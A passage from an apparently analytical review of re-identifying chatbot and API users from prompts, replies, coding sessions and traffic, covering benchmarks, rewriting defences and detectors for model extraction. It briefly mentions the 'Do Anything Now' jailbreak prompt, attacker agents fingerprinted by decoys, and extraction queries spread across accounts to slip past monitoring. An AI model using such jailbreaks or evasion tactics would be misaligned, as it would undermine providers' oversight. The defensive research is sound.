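The most surprising result, in the table's last row, is that UMA still reached an AUC of 0.887 at the hard level when given only the chatbot's responses. Wang and colleagues attribute this to mirroring, in which a chatbot picks up some of the user's style. They conclude that deleting a user's prompts from a log doesn't make the log anonymous.

The conclusion seems sound, but there are possible explanations other than mirroring. One user in Zhu and colleagues' study added "simple words only" and a word limit to requests on quite different subjects. The replies to such a person will all be short and plain because the chatbot is following instructions, not imitating the user. A user's choice of model could also affect the style of the replies. WildChat's users chose between two chatbots, and the models behind both changed during the year, so two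 replies in the style of GPT-4 are more likely to have gone to the same person than two replies from different models.

Language would be an even stronger clue. Only 53% of the turns in WildChat are in English, and Wang and colleagues don't mention leaving out the rest. When Pham and colleagues prepared a log of coding conversations, they dropped the few that weren't in English because language alone would have identified those users. If WildAuth includes several languages, a program could tell many pairs of users apart because one got replies in Russian and the other in Chinese.

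The interaction signal also relies on timestamps, which aren't part of the user's prompts or the model's replies. Timestamps can't explain the whole result, however, because LUAR uses only text and still reached 0.841 on the replies. To test for mirroring itself, researchers could have many people ask one model the same questions, in the same language and with no instructions about style, and see whether the replies could still be matched to the people who asked.

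The replies don't help a provider recognise a returning user, because it already has the prompts. Adding the replies to UMA's input lowered its AUC at the hard level from 0.921 to 0.902. The finding matters more to anyone who can see only a chatbot's output, and to companies that delete prompts and assume the replies are safe to keep.

### Recognising users by a single prompt

PromptPrint, a study by Patel and colleagues, set a harder task in which a program had to recognise an author from a single prompt. The study used 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. Half of the prompts were no longer than about 98 characters, roughly one sentence.

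Patel and colleagues' most accurate program combined TF-IDF with a network that represents a prompt's meaning. It picked the right user 64.2% of the time, barely more often than TF-IDF alone at 63.0%. The network alone was right 52.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that people reveal themselves by the words they choose rather than by what they want.

But the words people choose depend heavily on what they want. Someone who asks for twenty stories about the same video game will name its characters in most of the requests, and TF-IDF gives rare names like these a high weight. When Patel and colleagues let TF-IDF use 100,000 words and phrases instead of 5,000, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 65.9%. The added words and phrases are rarer, and could reflect personal quirks or subject matter. The study did not separate training prompts from test prompts by date or topic, so its results are open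 to the same doubt as those of the browsing studies that split their data at random.

The results do show how much a provider would need to know about each user. This is how often TF-IDF picked the right one:

| Known users | 5 prompts each | 10 prompts each | 20 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.0% | 66.9% | 76.9% |
| 500 | 43.5% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| 1,034 | 38.7% | 57.3% | 62.3% |

Accuracy improves a lot when the number of prompts per user rises from 5 to 10, and less from 10 to 20, so even a short-lived account could leave enough prompts to be worth comparing. With ten times as many users, accuracy at 20 prompts each drops by about 15 percentage points.

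All of these figures come from closed-set tests. In the open-set test described earlier, TF-IDF accepted only 16.6% of genuine prompts at a false acceptance rate of 1%.

#### Rewording the prompts

Patel and colleagues also tried to disguise the test prompts in three ways. They swapped up to 30% of the adjectives and adverbs for synonyms, replaced up to 30% of the letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, or had a language model rewrite the whole prompt.

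| Disguise | Right user picked |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
| Synonyms (30%) | 64.1% |
| Lookalike letters (30%) | 56.4% |
| Full rewrite | 42.9% |

Swapping in synonyms made no difference, probably because the nouns and verbs stayed the same. Fully rewriting the prompts reduced accuracy sharply, to 42.9%, but that is still about 350 times the 0.12% expected from guessing at random among about 828 users. Patel and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they write that the fingerprint "vanishes entirely".

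Mostly the subject of a prompt survives rewriting, because the rewriting model was supposed to keep the meaning. A returning offender who rewords every prompt might therefore still be recognisable if they continue the same project, but perhaps not if they change it. Patel and colleagues tested rewriting under easy conditions, since their program had never seen a rewritten prompt. A provider that suspected rewriting could run its stored prompts through a similar model and compare the results with the suspect prompts. Pham and colleagues, who count a user as found if even one conversation identifies them, saw little benefit from rewriting.

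### Is the style paradox real?

Patel and colleagues report that users have distinctive but inconsistent styles, which they call the uniqueness-consistency paradox. This finding may come from the formula for d′, which ignores whether genuine users or strangers scored higher.

If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the d′ of 0.95 for style should correspond to an AUC of about 0.75 when genuine users score higher and about 0.25 when strangers do. The reported AUC was 0.276, so the style scores do differ between the two groups, but strangers tended to score higher than genuine users.

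The rewriting test shows that d′ is not a reliable measure of how distinctive people's prompts are. On undisguised prompts, the combined program had a d′ of 0.471 and an AUC of 0.603. After the full rewrite, d′ rose to 0.967 while the AUC fell to 0.236. If d′ measured distinctiveness, this rise would mean that rewriting people's prompts makes them about twice as easy to tell apart.

Strangers' prompts tend to score better than genuine ones because the test compares each genuine prompt only with its own author's average, but compares each stranger's prompt with about 828 known users and keeps the best score. If the comparisons are independent, a genuine score that beats 99.9% of single comparisons with strangers will beat the best of 828 only about 44% of the time (0.999 to the power of 828). The scores can therefore contain a good deal of information about the author even when the AUC is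 below 0.5.

A different test would be needed to show that people's styles are highly distinctive. It would use one random stranger for each genuine comparison and a d′ that shows which average is higher.

### Why the two studies disagree

WildAuth and PromptPrint use the same log, but one reports an AUC of 0.92 and the other a best AUC of 0.62. Three differences in the tests could explain the gap.

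Wang and colleagues compare whole dialogues, whereas Patel and colleagues compare a single prompt with the average of 16 others. More text should help, as pooling did in the browsing studies. Training can't be the main reason for the gap between their results, although UMA learned from thousands of example pairs which differences matter and PromptPrint's AUC comes from a plain similarity between word counts. Both studies also tried plain similarity between short character sequences, which reached 0.901 at WildAuth's easy level but only 0.568 in PromptPrint. The easy level is the fairest comparison because, like PromptPrint, it doesn't control for topic.

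The choice of strangers probably matters most. In WildAuth, a genuine pair has to outscore one pair of strangers, while in PromptPrint, a genuine prompt has to outscore a stranger's best result among 828. If all scores followed bell curves of equal width and the comparisons were independent, UMA's AUC of 0.92 would fall to about 0.13 under PromptPrint's rule, and PromptPrint's 0.62 would rise to about 0.99 under WildAuth's. Real scores don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the converted figures are only rough, but they show that PromptPrint's lower AUC isn't evidence of a weaker method.

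PromptPrint's rule is closer to the conditions a provider would face, though the number of wrong matches would also depend on how few new accounts belong to returning offenders.

The 0.99 is also suspicious, because it would mean that plain word counts from a single sentence identify people better than a trained program does with two whole conversations. The assumptions behind the calculation may be wrong, or some of PromptPrint's "users" may be very easy to recognise because they send almost the same prompt every time.

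### Repeated templates

WildChat is full of such prompts. People connected scripts to the free chatbots and sent the same text thousands of times with a few words changed. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) reports that a few users contributed many similar prompts. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) reports that removing near-duplicates cut WildChat from about 990,000 conversations to about 520,000. One template alone accounts for 81,196 conversations, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025).

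The problem is worse in the later, larger version of the log, where Hicke and Tomlinson found that templates make up 39% of conversations. Most of the biggest templates appeared after September 2024, too late to affect WildAuth or PromptPrint. One exception is a long prompt asking the chatbot to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney. Deng and colleagues had already noticed a cluster of Midjourney prompts in the original log.

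Templates can make users easier or harder to recognise. Any program can recognise a user who has their own template, but it is matching the template rather than the person's habits. When many users share a template, the program confuses them because their prompts look alike.

The first kind is the bigger worry for PromptPrint. Patel and colleagues don't list removing duplicates among their filters, and ranking users by number of prompts favours scripts. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) used a filter for repeated text that flagged 5,777 of about 98,000 English-language users, or 6%, as scripted. The share is probably higher among the most active users. Nobody has published how many of PromptPrint's 1,034 users were scripts, but if 300 were and the program recognised them every time, its accuracy on everyone else would be about 50%, compared with 64.2% overall.

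WildAuth is probably less exposed, because a script that sends one request and collects one answer wouldn't produce a four-turn dialogue, but Wang and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates either. Pham and colleagues deleted any group of conversations that shared opening or closing text but came from more than one user, after checking by hand and finding that most were written by bots.

A private template is useful evidence for a provider. If a banned account and a new one send the same unusual 500-character instruction, an ordinary text search will find it without any model of the user's habits. Shared templates are more likely to mislead, and they are common in the conversations a provider would be investigating. Zhao and colleagues found that many WildChat users had tried to get around the chatbot's safety rules with prompts copied word for word from the internet. The best known,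 "Do Anything Now", appears 2,337 times and came from 531 users. A program that treated it as a personal habit would link hundreds of people who had only copied the same post. The provider would have to remove such text before comparing accounts, which may leave only a line or two of the user's own writing.

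## Can a provider match anonymous conversations to accounts it knows?

A provider searching for a banned user has old logs from known accounts and must compare them with new conversations, most of which come from people who have never used the service before. Neither of the two main WildChat studies sets up the problem this way. PromptAnonBench, Pham and colleagues' September 2026 benchmark, comes closest because it keeps the conversations in chronological order and includes strangers whom the program should not match to any known account.

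Some services pass people's prompts on to an AI company without revealing who sent them. Pham and colleagues studied how private this is by testing whether the company could still recognise its users from the text. A company looking for a banned user has to solve much the same problem.

### How the test works

The benchmark has over 175,000 conversations from more than 25,000 users, nearly all of them from WildChat. The rest are sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected these sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool made by the company Entire and agreed to publish the logs alongside their code. The first release, from April 2026, has almost 6,000 sessions from about 200 public projects, and about 85% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

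Pham and colleagues sort each log by date, treat the newest quarter of the conversations as anonymous, and take the known accounts from the rest. The program should match people in the newest quarter to their accounts if they also appear in the older data; the others have no known account.

For each anonymous conversation, the program does the following:

1. It turns the conversation into an embedding, using a general-purpose model such as Google's Gemini Embedding 2.
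2. It looks for the most similar known user. The nearest-neighbour method finds the single most similar older conversation and picks its author. The nearest-centroid method first averages each known user's embeddings, then picks the user with the closest average.
3. It calculates how confident it is in that choice. If the confidence is below a threshold, it treats the author as a stranger.

The two methods in the second step can disagree. Suppose a known user has asked about tax in half of their conversations and about cooking in the other half. The average of these conversations lies between the two subjects and may not be close to either. A new question about tax will be much closer to one of the old tax conversations than to the average. For someone who always works on the same thing, the average is more reliable, because one unusual conversation has little effect on it.

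Pham and colleagues also tried training logistic regression, a standard classifier, on the known users' conversations, and replacing the embeddings with counts of short character sequences.

#### Counting people instead of conversations

The main score counts people, and one conversation is enough to count a known user as found or a stranger as wrongly accepted.

Under this rule, heavy users are easier to find but also more likely to be wrongly accused. If each of a stranger's conversations has a 1% chance of a false match, and the chances are independent, a stranger with 10 conversations has about a 10% chance of at least one false match, and a stranger with 50 has about a 39% chance.

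The score also does not count some wrong matches. If the program matches one of a known user's 20 anonymous conversations to the right account and six to other people's accounts, the user still counts as found. The provider would have seven matches and no way of knowing which one was correct.

### Coding users are much easier to find

The table gives the results at a threshold where the program wrongly accepts 10% of strangers, with no time gap between the known and the anonymous conversations.

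| | Coding sessions | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Known users found | about 50–75% | up to 10% |
| Known users found by random guessing | at most 5% | at most 1% |

The range for coding sessions covers the different methods that used Gemini embeddings. It is very uncertain because it comes from only about 30 people. If a method identifies 18 of 30 people (60%), its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%, so differences between the methods may be due to chance.

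The program had far more users to choose from in WildChat, which partly explains why its result there looks much worse. In both logs, the best methods identified the right user at least ten times as often as guessing did. The coding users also had nearly four times as many conversations each, which gave the program more data on each person. Pham and colleagues think this difference is why the nearest-centroid method did well on coding sessions, while nearest neighbour and logistic regression did better on WildChat. Longer conversations also helped, at least for the methods that used embeddings.

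Character sequences were less effective than embeddings on coding sessions. On WildChat, character sequences with logistic regression matched or slightly outperformed the embeddings at low false acceptance rates. A provider may therefore not need a computationally intensive model to get these results from ordinary chats.

On WildChat, logistic regression matched noticeably more conversations than the other methods but identified no more users. Its extra matches must have come mostly from users it had already identified through another conversation. It would therefore do little to help a provider find more banned users, but a provider that wants several pieces of evidence about each suspect might prefer it.

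Pham and colleagues also let the program name several candidates for each conversation. This barely helped on coding sessions, because when the program's confidence passed the threshold, its first choice was usually right. It helped more on WildChat, where the first choice was wrong more often. In early experiments, they also had a language model reorder the candidates, but this cost more and has not yet beaten the simpler methods.

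### What a match means for the person accused

On WildChat, the program finds at most 10% of known users while wrongly accepting 10% of strangers. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 apparently new users, of whom 100 have used the service before. The program correctly matches at most 10 of those 100, and it also matches 990 of the 9,900 strangers to accounts that aren't theirs. If the provider accuses everyone with a match, it accuses about 1,000 people and is right about 10 of them at best, or 1%. Because 1% of the users checked were returning, the provider would do as well by choosing whom to accuse at random.

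When the program matches strangers to known accounts at the same rate as it matches returning users, a match doesn't make it any more likely that the person has used the service before, however many users are returning. The evidence is a little weaker than this implies, because the program will also match some returning users to the wrong account. Someone accused on this evidence alone could fairly reply that one stranger in ten would also have been accused.

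The match does give some information about which account the person had, if they had one. WildChat has thousands of known users, and the program picks the right one far more often than chance. If a provider already had good reason to think a banned user had returned, for example because the new account uploaded a file that only a few banned accounts had ever held, the program could help choose among those accounts.

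The coding result is better, but it would still lead to many false accusations. With the same 10,000 new users, the program would find 50 to 75 of the 100 returning ones and wrongly match 990 strangers, so only about 5–7% of its matches would be right. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches, but very low error rates are hard to measure with so few people in the test. If there were 30 strangers, for instance, each false match would add more than three percentage points to the measured error rate.

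In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that 90% of matches are right, and the program still finds up to 68% of people. This figure is closer to what an accused person would want to know. One of their tests splits people's Reddit histories by date, much as PromptAnonBench splits its logs. But the 90% depends on the mix of people in the test. If strangers made up a larger share, as they would among a provider's new users, the same threshold would produce a larger share of wrong matches.

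A real provider might do better than the WildChat result suggests. One reason is that WildChat defines users partly by network address, so someone who changes address can appear in the newest quarter as a new user. If the program matches that person to their old address, the benchmark counts the correct match as a false acceptance.

A provider could also pool its evidence, as the browsing studies did, and require several conversations under the new account to all match the same banned account. This would remove many chance errors, but not those caused by two people repeatedly asking about the same subject.

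### Grouping conversations when no account is known

Pham and colleagues also tested how well a program can group anonymous conversations by author. They tested it on the newest quarter of each log and used the older data only to tune the settings.

One of the methods tested, connected components, links every pair of conversations whose similarity is above a threshold, then puts all conversations joined by a chain of links in the same group. A single bad link can therefore merge two people's groups. A second method, Leiden, looks for groups with many links inside them and few to the outside, so it is less sensitive to one bad link. Leiden did best on coding sessions, while connected components did best on WildChat by a small margin.

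The precision and recall described earlier apply to a single conversation. Pham and colleagues score a whole set of groups by averaging each measure over all conversations, a method called BCubed. Suppose Ana wrote four conversations and Ben wrote two, and the program sorts them into two groups. Group 1 has three of Ana's and one of Ben's, and group 2 has one from each.

| Conversation | Share of its group by the same author (precision) | Share of the author's conversations in its group (recall) |
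|---|---|---|
| Ana's three in group 1 | 3/4 each | 3/4 each |
| Ben's one in group 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Ana's one in group 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ben's one in group 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Average over all six** | **0.58** | **0.58** |

The F score is also 0.58 here, near the top of what Pham and colleagues achieved. Their methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on coding sessions and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat.

The naive baselines scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. One puts every conversation in its own group, which gives perfect precision but poor recall. Another puts all conversations in a single group, which gives perfect recall but poor precision. These baselines would do quite well with two authors, as in the example, but they get worse as the number of authors grows. If 100 people wrote 10 conversations each, separate groups would score 0.18 and a single group 0.02.

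The program's groups partly reflect who wrote the conversations, but they are too unreliable to act on without checking. If precision and recall are both 0.5, then for an average conversation, half of its group was written by other people and half of its author's conversations are outside the group. A provider that banned everyone in a group because one person was building malware would punish many unrelated people.

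Sets of groups with the same F score can differ in how useful they are. Precision of 0.9 with recall of 0.35 also gives an F score of about 0.5, but these groups would be far more useful to an investigator because nearly everything in them would belong together. A provider should probably choose settings that favour precision, and accept that one person's conversations will end up in several groups.

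### Do older logs still help?

In both logs, the program recognised fewer people when the known conversations were older, though it still did much better than guessing. The benchmark can't separate the effect of changes in what people wrote about and how they wrote from the effect of the changing mix of known users and strangers.

The gaps are also shorter than they sound, because a "quarter" here means a quarter of the conversations in date order, not three months. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which uses the same coding log, reports that developers recorded the sessions between January and April 2026, so the oldest and newest are at most about four months apart. The log also grew quickly after Entire launched its tool in February, so a gap of one quarter may be only a few weeks. This test therefore can't show whether a provider could recognise a coding user it banned a year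 earlier.

There is a little evidence from code itself that developers' habits drift over time. Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020) found this in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*. They divided each developer's work on a large project, in date order, into ten equal parts, most of which covered 4 to 12 months, then trained a program on one part and tested it on the others.

Adding more old data did not reliably improve the results either, and sometimes made them worse. Patel and colleagues did get better accuracy with more prompts per user, but they kept the number of users fixed. In PromptAnonBench, older data adds conversations from the same people but also adds more people, each of whom is another possible false match. A provider can avoid much of this problem by searching only the accounts it has banned and keeping long logs for those.

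### Why rewriting made so little difference

Pham and colleagues tested several ways for users to hide. One tool removes identifying details and makes the wording more neutral, and another changes the style of the text. They also developed a defence that leaves the user's words unchanged and adds text intended to mislead the matching program.

None of these greatly reduced the number of people found. The first two tools kept most of the meaning, as their users would want. A language model rated how much of each request survived on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first tool about 4.8 on both logs and the second 4.5 on coding sessions and 4.2 on WildChat. Since the embeddings mainly represent what a conversation is about, a tool that preserves the meaning also preserves most of what the program uses.

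A fourth tool changed the text so heavily that it became unintelligible, with an average score of 1.6. The program still found about 40–50% of the coding users at the same false acceptance rate. For each user it found, at least one conversation must have kept enough of the original text to identify them.

Patel and colleagues found a larger effect, with accuracy falling by a third after a full rewrite. The results probably differ mainly because of how the two studies count. Patel and colleagues scored each prompt separately, so every prompt the program no longer recognised lowered the result. PromptAnonBench counts a user as hidden only if the rewriting works on all of their conversations.

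Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the program has a 20% chance of matching each conversation correctly, and rewriting reduces that by a third, as in Patel and colleagues' test, to about 13.4%. If the chances are independent, this is how often it would find the user:

| Conversations | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% |
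| 30 | 99.9% | 99% |

A loss that is large for one conversation almost disappears for someone with 30. Having more conversations will help less than the table suggests, because one person's conversations resemble each other and so are not independent.

The number of conversations per user can't be the whole explanation. WildChat's users average only about seven conversations each, and even fewer in the newest quarter, yet rewriting had little effect on them either. The kind of evidence also matters, because Patel and colleagues' program relied heavily on particular words in single short prompts, while PromptAnonBench used the meaning of whole conversations.

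The results of the grouping test fit this explanation. The test scores every conversation, so one recognisable conversation can't make up for several well-hidden ones. The added text consistently lowered these scores more than the other defences did. Pham and colleagues warn that a provider could get round this defence fairly easily if it knew what to look for.

Neither study tested rewriting on people who had also changed the subject, and they are probably the hardest to match.

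### Does a coding session reveal the person or the project?

A programmer may spend weeks on one project and mention the same files, functions and libraries in nearly every session. If the matching program links two sessions because both mention the same unusual function, it has recognised the project but not necessarily the person. The more people who work on the project, the less likely it is that both sessions came from the same person.

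The coding log offers many opportunities to recognise a project rather than a person. Baumann and colleagues removed names, email addresses, phone numbers and passwords before releasing it, but their list of removed items doesn't include project, file or function names. The most common specific request, about 19% of prompts, was for help understanding existing code, and it is hard to ask about a piece of code without naming it. None of Pham and colleagues' results distinguish recognising the person from recognising the project.

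Researchers who identify programmers from their code had met this problem earlier. Bogomolov and colleagues reached about 98% accuracy with 40 programmers, each of whom had written a project alone. Each programmer's training and test files came from the same project, so the model could do well by recognising the project's naming conventions. The researchers then tested code from IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool that hundreds of people have worked on. They kept the developers and the pieces of code the same, and changed only how far apart in the project the training and test code were. Accuracy fell from 48% when the two could come from neighbouring parts of the project to 22% when they came from distant parts.

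More than half of the program's success therefore depended on where in the project people worked. The remaining 22% is still several times better than guessing at random among 21 developers, so some personal habits carried over.

Other research suggests that those habits can be strong evidence of identity when there is enough material. *Git Blame Who?* (2017) reports up to 99% accuracy in identifying which of 106 programmers wrote small fragments of code. The program had data on which fragments shared an author, just as a provider has records of which sessions come from one account. However, the true author was always among the 106 candidates, which makes the task much easier than searching for a banned user.

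Coding habits may also be less useful for recognising users now that an agent writes much of the code. In 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent wrote practically all the code that the developer kept. Users mostly contribute instructions and complaints, and they correct or interrupt the agent in close to half of all turns. The way a person objects to bad work might be a more lasting habit than the way they name files, but this would need to be tested separately.

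Such a test would compare different developers on the same project, and the same developer on different projects. The coding log may now be large enough for this. By September 2026 it covered 707 projects, and about 16% of its sessions came from Entire's own project, which probably has several developers. If the program confused colleagues with each other and failed to recognise people when they changed projects, most of its 50–75% result would come from recognising projects.

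A match on the project could still help a provider, because a banned user may return to finish the same ransomware. But attackers share tools, so project names can mislead in the same way as the copied prompts in WildChat. Two strangers who download the same public malware kit will paste in the same file names and ask about the same errors. Before acting on a match, a provider could remove every name that also appears in public code and check whether the two accounts still look alike.

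## Do API logs identify a person, a program or an agent?

Most of the coding sessions in PromptAnonBench came with a developer's username. Much of an AI company's traffic has no such label, because it arrives through an API, the interface that lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. Each request carries a key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. That customer may be one programmer or an app with thousands of users. Pham and colleagues note that WildChat's conversations reached OpenAI's models through the API, so all of WildChat's users may have looked to OpenAI like a single customer.

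### When software sends the prompts

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the logs of Alibaba's cloud service, where a "client" may be a person or an application such as a chatbot. For one model, 29 of the 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Over two days, the busiest clients' request rates rose and fell, but their prompt lengths and the unevenness of their request timing stayed mostly stable. These patterns probably come from applications, so a provider that recognised all 29 clients might not have recognised any person.

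In a chat log, the gap between two prompts includes the time a person needs to read and type. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin et al., 2026) analyses a year of API traffic from a company that hosts thousands of models, with 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. About half of a user's repeat requests to the same model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, which is too fast for typing. API traffic still has daily patterns, but they may come from scheduled jobs or the combined routines of an app's customers. Nixon and colleagues suspect that heavy users who call a wide range of models may be automated applications, proxies or programs that pick a model for each request.

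Often, most of the text in an API log isn't the user's. An app for lawyers might put a lawyer's two-line question after 2,000 words of fixed instructions, known as a system prompt, and add documents it has looked up. The provider also doesn't receive the user's typing rhythm or mouse movements.

A provider can still usually tell which requests belong to one conversation, because chat apps tend to resend the earlier messages with each new one. Nixon and colleagues did not have the text, so they looked for requests slightly longer than an earlier prompt and its reply combined. If a prompt of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) got a reply of 200, a request of 730 tokens from the same user is probably the next turn. This method can divide a shared key's log into conversations, but it can't show which conversations come from the same person.

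### Whose habit is it?

A pattern that keeps appearing in an API log may belong to any of these:

| Source of the pattern | What recurs in the log | Who else would match |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Phrasing, working hours, ways of correcting the model | Few people, if nobody shares the key |
| A company's codebase | File, function and library names | Colleagues on the same project |
| A system prompt | The same opening text in every request | Anyone who copied or bought the prompt |
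| An agent framework | Tool descriptions, retries, the order of actions | Everyone who downloaded it |
| A reseller | An odd mix of subjects, languages and hours | All of the reseller's customers |

Resellers can route many people through one account and one person through many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller's account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account had seemed to belong to someone drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, but the application was about an hour's work by one customer.

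In another case, according to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day on average. Each account could have looked like a light user with unusually varied interests, and one customer's requests might have been spread across many accounts.

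Keys, like accounts, can also be stolen. Anthropic reports that an attacker used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A sudden change in behaviour might reveal such a theft, but only if the victim's own use had been regular.

### Two accounts that run the same tool

Anthropic notes that public hacking frameworks such as PentAGI give much of the same scaffolding to anyone who downloads them. Suppose a provider bans an account that ran such a tool, and a stranger then opens an account and runs the same one. Each request contains 1,000 distinct words, with the same 900 coming from the tool and 100 from the user, and the two users' own words don't overlap.

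Cosine similarity is a standard way to compare word counts. It is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. If both texts have 1,000 words and no word repeats within a text, it equals the number of shared words divided by 1,000. The stranger scores 900/1,000, or 0.90, against the banned account. If the banned user returns with a different tool and repeats 30 of their own 100 words, they score only 30/1,000, or 0.03.

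| New account | Whole request | Tool's text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger with the same tool | 0.90 | 0 |
| Banned user with a different tool | 0.03 | 0.30 |

TF-IDF can make the error worse. If 50 of 100,000 accounts run the tool, each of the tool's distinctive words gets a weight of ln(100,000/50), or about 7.6, while a word that half of all accounts use gets only 0.7. The provider could avoid this by calculating the weights among those 50 accounts only. The tool's words appear in the logs of all 50, so their weight is ln(50/50), which is zero.

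If the banned user still runs the shared tool, their anonymity set shrinks to the 50 accounts that do. To narrow the set further, the provider would need evidence that the tool doesn't supply, such as the user's own edits to the tool, their choice of targets, or how they step in when an attack fails.

### Recognising an agent

Several researchers have tried to recognise the software itself. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether a program could detect when two conversations were with the same agent, which they define as a particular model with a particular system prompt. Their intended use was to help an investigator who receives scam messages on two platforms and wants to know whether they have the same source.

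White and colleagues had one language model, which they call the detective, hold ordinary conversations with many agents, built by combining six models with 40 system prompts. They trained a network called a cross-encoder, which reads two transcripts together and estimates the probability that they come from the same agent. They trained it on conversations using 15 of the prompts and tested it on conversations using 5 others. Both conversations in a pair were on the same topic, and both agents used the same model, so the network could not use differences in topic or model to tell agents apart.

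| Conversations per agent | AUC | Genuine matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 36.7% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 76.1% | 7.3% |

Pooling conversations helps a great deal, as it did in the browsing studies. But even with 50 conversations, comparing an agent with 100 unrelated agents would produce about seven false matches at this threshold. The test also used only five new prompts, a small sample of those people might write.

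These results concern configurations of prompt and model, not humans. No human took part in the main test. The detective played the user, and the cross-encoder received only the agents' replies. The test would count two strangers running the same prompt on the same model as a genuine match, and one person running two different prompts as two agents. White and colleagues treat a shared prompt and model as a sign that two scams come from the same criminal organisation. That is reasonable if one organisation keeps the prompt to itself, but not if the prompt circulates, as "Do Anything Now" did among WildChat's users.

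They also tried the method on conversations with suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The AUC was 0.96, but it fell to 0.81 once they removed messages that the same scammer had repeated almost word for word. Much of the first result therefore came from repeated text. Even the lower score only measures how well the method recognises a scammer's account, which might be run by one person, several workers or a program.

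A system prompt can sometimes identify its owner. White and colleagues warn that the unusual instructions people write for their own assistants could reveal who they are. An AI company has little need for a cross-encoder to find these instructions, because it receives the system prompt with the request and can compare it using an ordinary text search. A cross-encoder is more useful to outsiders, who see only what the agent writes.

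#### The software around the model

An agent also has a harness, which *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) defines as the software that assembles what the model reads, gives it tools, carries out its actions and determines when to stop. The harness affects both what an observer sees and what the model does.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used decoy services to identify the harnesses and models of attacking agents. They designed the decoys to be services that an agent would want to break into. Some harnesses replace passwords with a mask before the model reads them, so if an agent tries to log in with a masked password, the decoy's owner can infer that it uses such a harness. Pasquini and colleagues identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs, and the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They describe their aim as finding out "what" is attacking,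 rather than the traditional "who".

The agents someone uses can also hint at their occupation, which narrows down the candidates but falls far short of identifying the person. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recognised which of 50 agents someone was using from the size and timing of encrypted data, with an F1 of 0.866. They then used the mix of agents to guess which of 12 occupational groups the user belonged to. The right group was in the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real participants. Random guessing would achieve about 25% if the groups were equally common.

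### Finding related queries across accounts

Researchers have studied cross-account patterns mainly to stop model extraction, in which someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts so that none of them looks unusual. In one test in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), with 1,000 queries per user, a single user extracted 28% of the model by the paper's measure, three users working together extracted 51%, and five extracted 69%. Calculating the combined figure requires knowing which users are working together. *FDINet* (2023) proposed identifying them by testing whether two customers' past queries look like the same attack. Two strangers who use the same attack method could presumably match too.

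More recent detectors analyse traffic in bulk. The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares a batch of 1,500 queries, possibly from many users, with normal traffic. It caught 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the queries came from an attacker, and raised a false alarm on 0.3% of normal batches. But it flags whole batches rather than individual accounts, so someone still has to find out who sent the queries.

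Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, built a detector that does pick out accounts, and tested it by adding simulated campaigns to WildChat. It works in four steps:

1. It turns each query into an embedding and summarises the topics each account asks about.
2. It compares the summary with the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic.
3. It looks for a group of accounts whose topics depart from the ordinary in the same direction.
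4. It raises an alarm if this group stands out more than the most closely coordinated groups of ordinary users did in past weeks.

When 50 accounts asked questions from one mathematics dataset, versions of this detector raised an alarm in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Detectors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost nothing. In earlier tests, nearly all the accounts in the flagged group belonged to the campaign, but the group contained only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts.

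Khilar also tested Liu and colleagues' method on the WildChat data, where it raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, compared with a false-alarm rate of 0.3% in Liu and colleagues' own test. The difference probably arises because Liu and colleagues drew their normal batches and reference traffic from the same pool, whereas real users' interests change from week to week.

#### Coordination is not identity

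The main difficulty is that ordinary users coordinate too. A company testing a model on a standard set of mathematics problems, using 3 or 10 accounts, set off one version of Khilar's detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as a real extraction campaign did. Khilar shows that no method based on queries alone can fully solve this. If an ordinary group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, no such method can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. With π at 10% and α at 1%, the limit is 10%.

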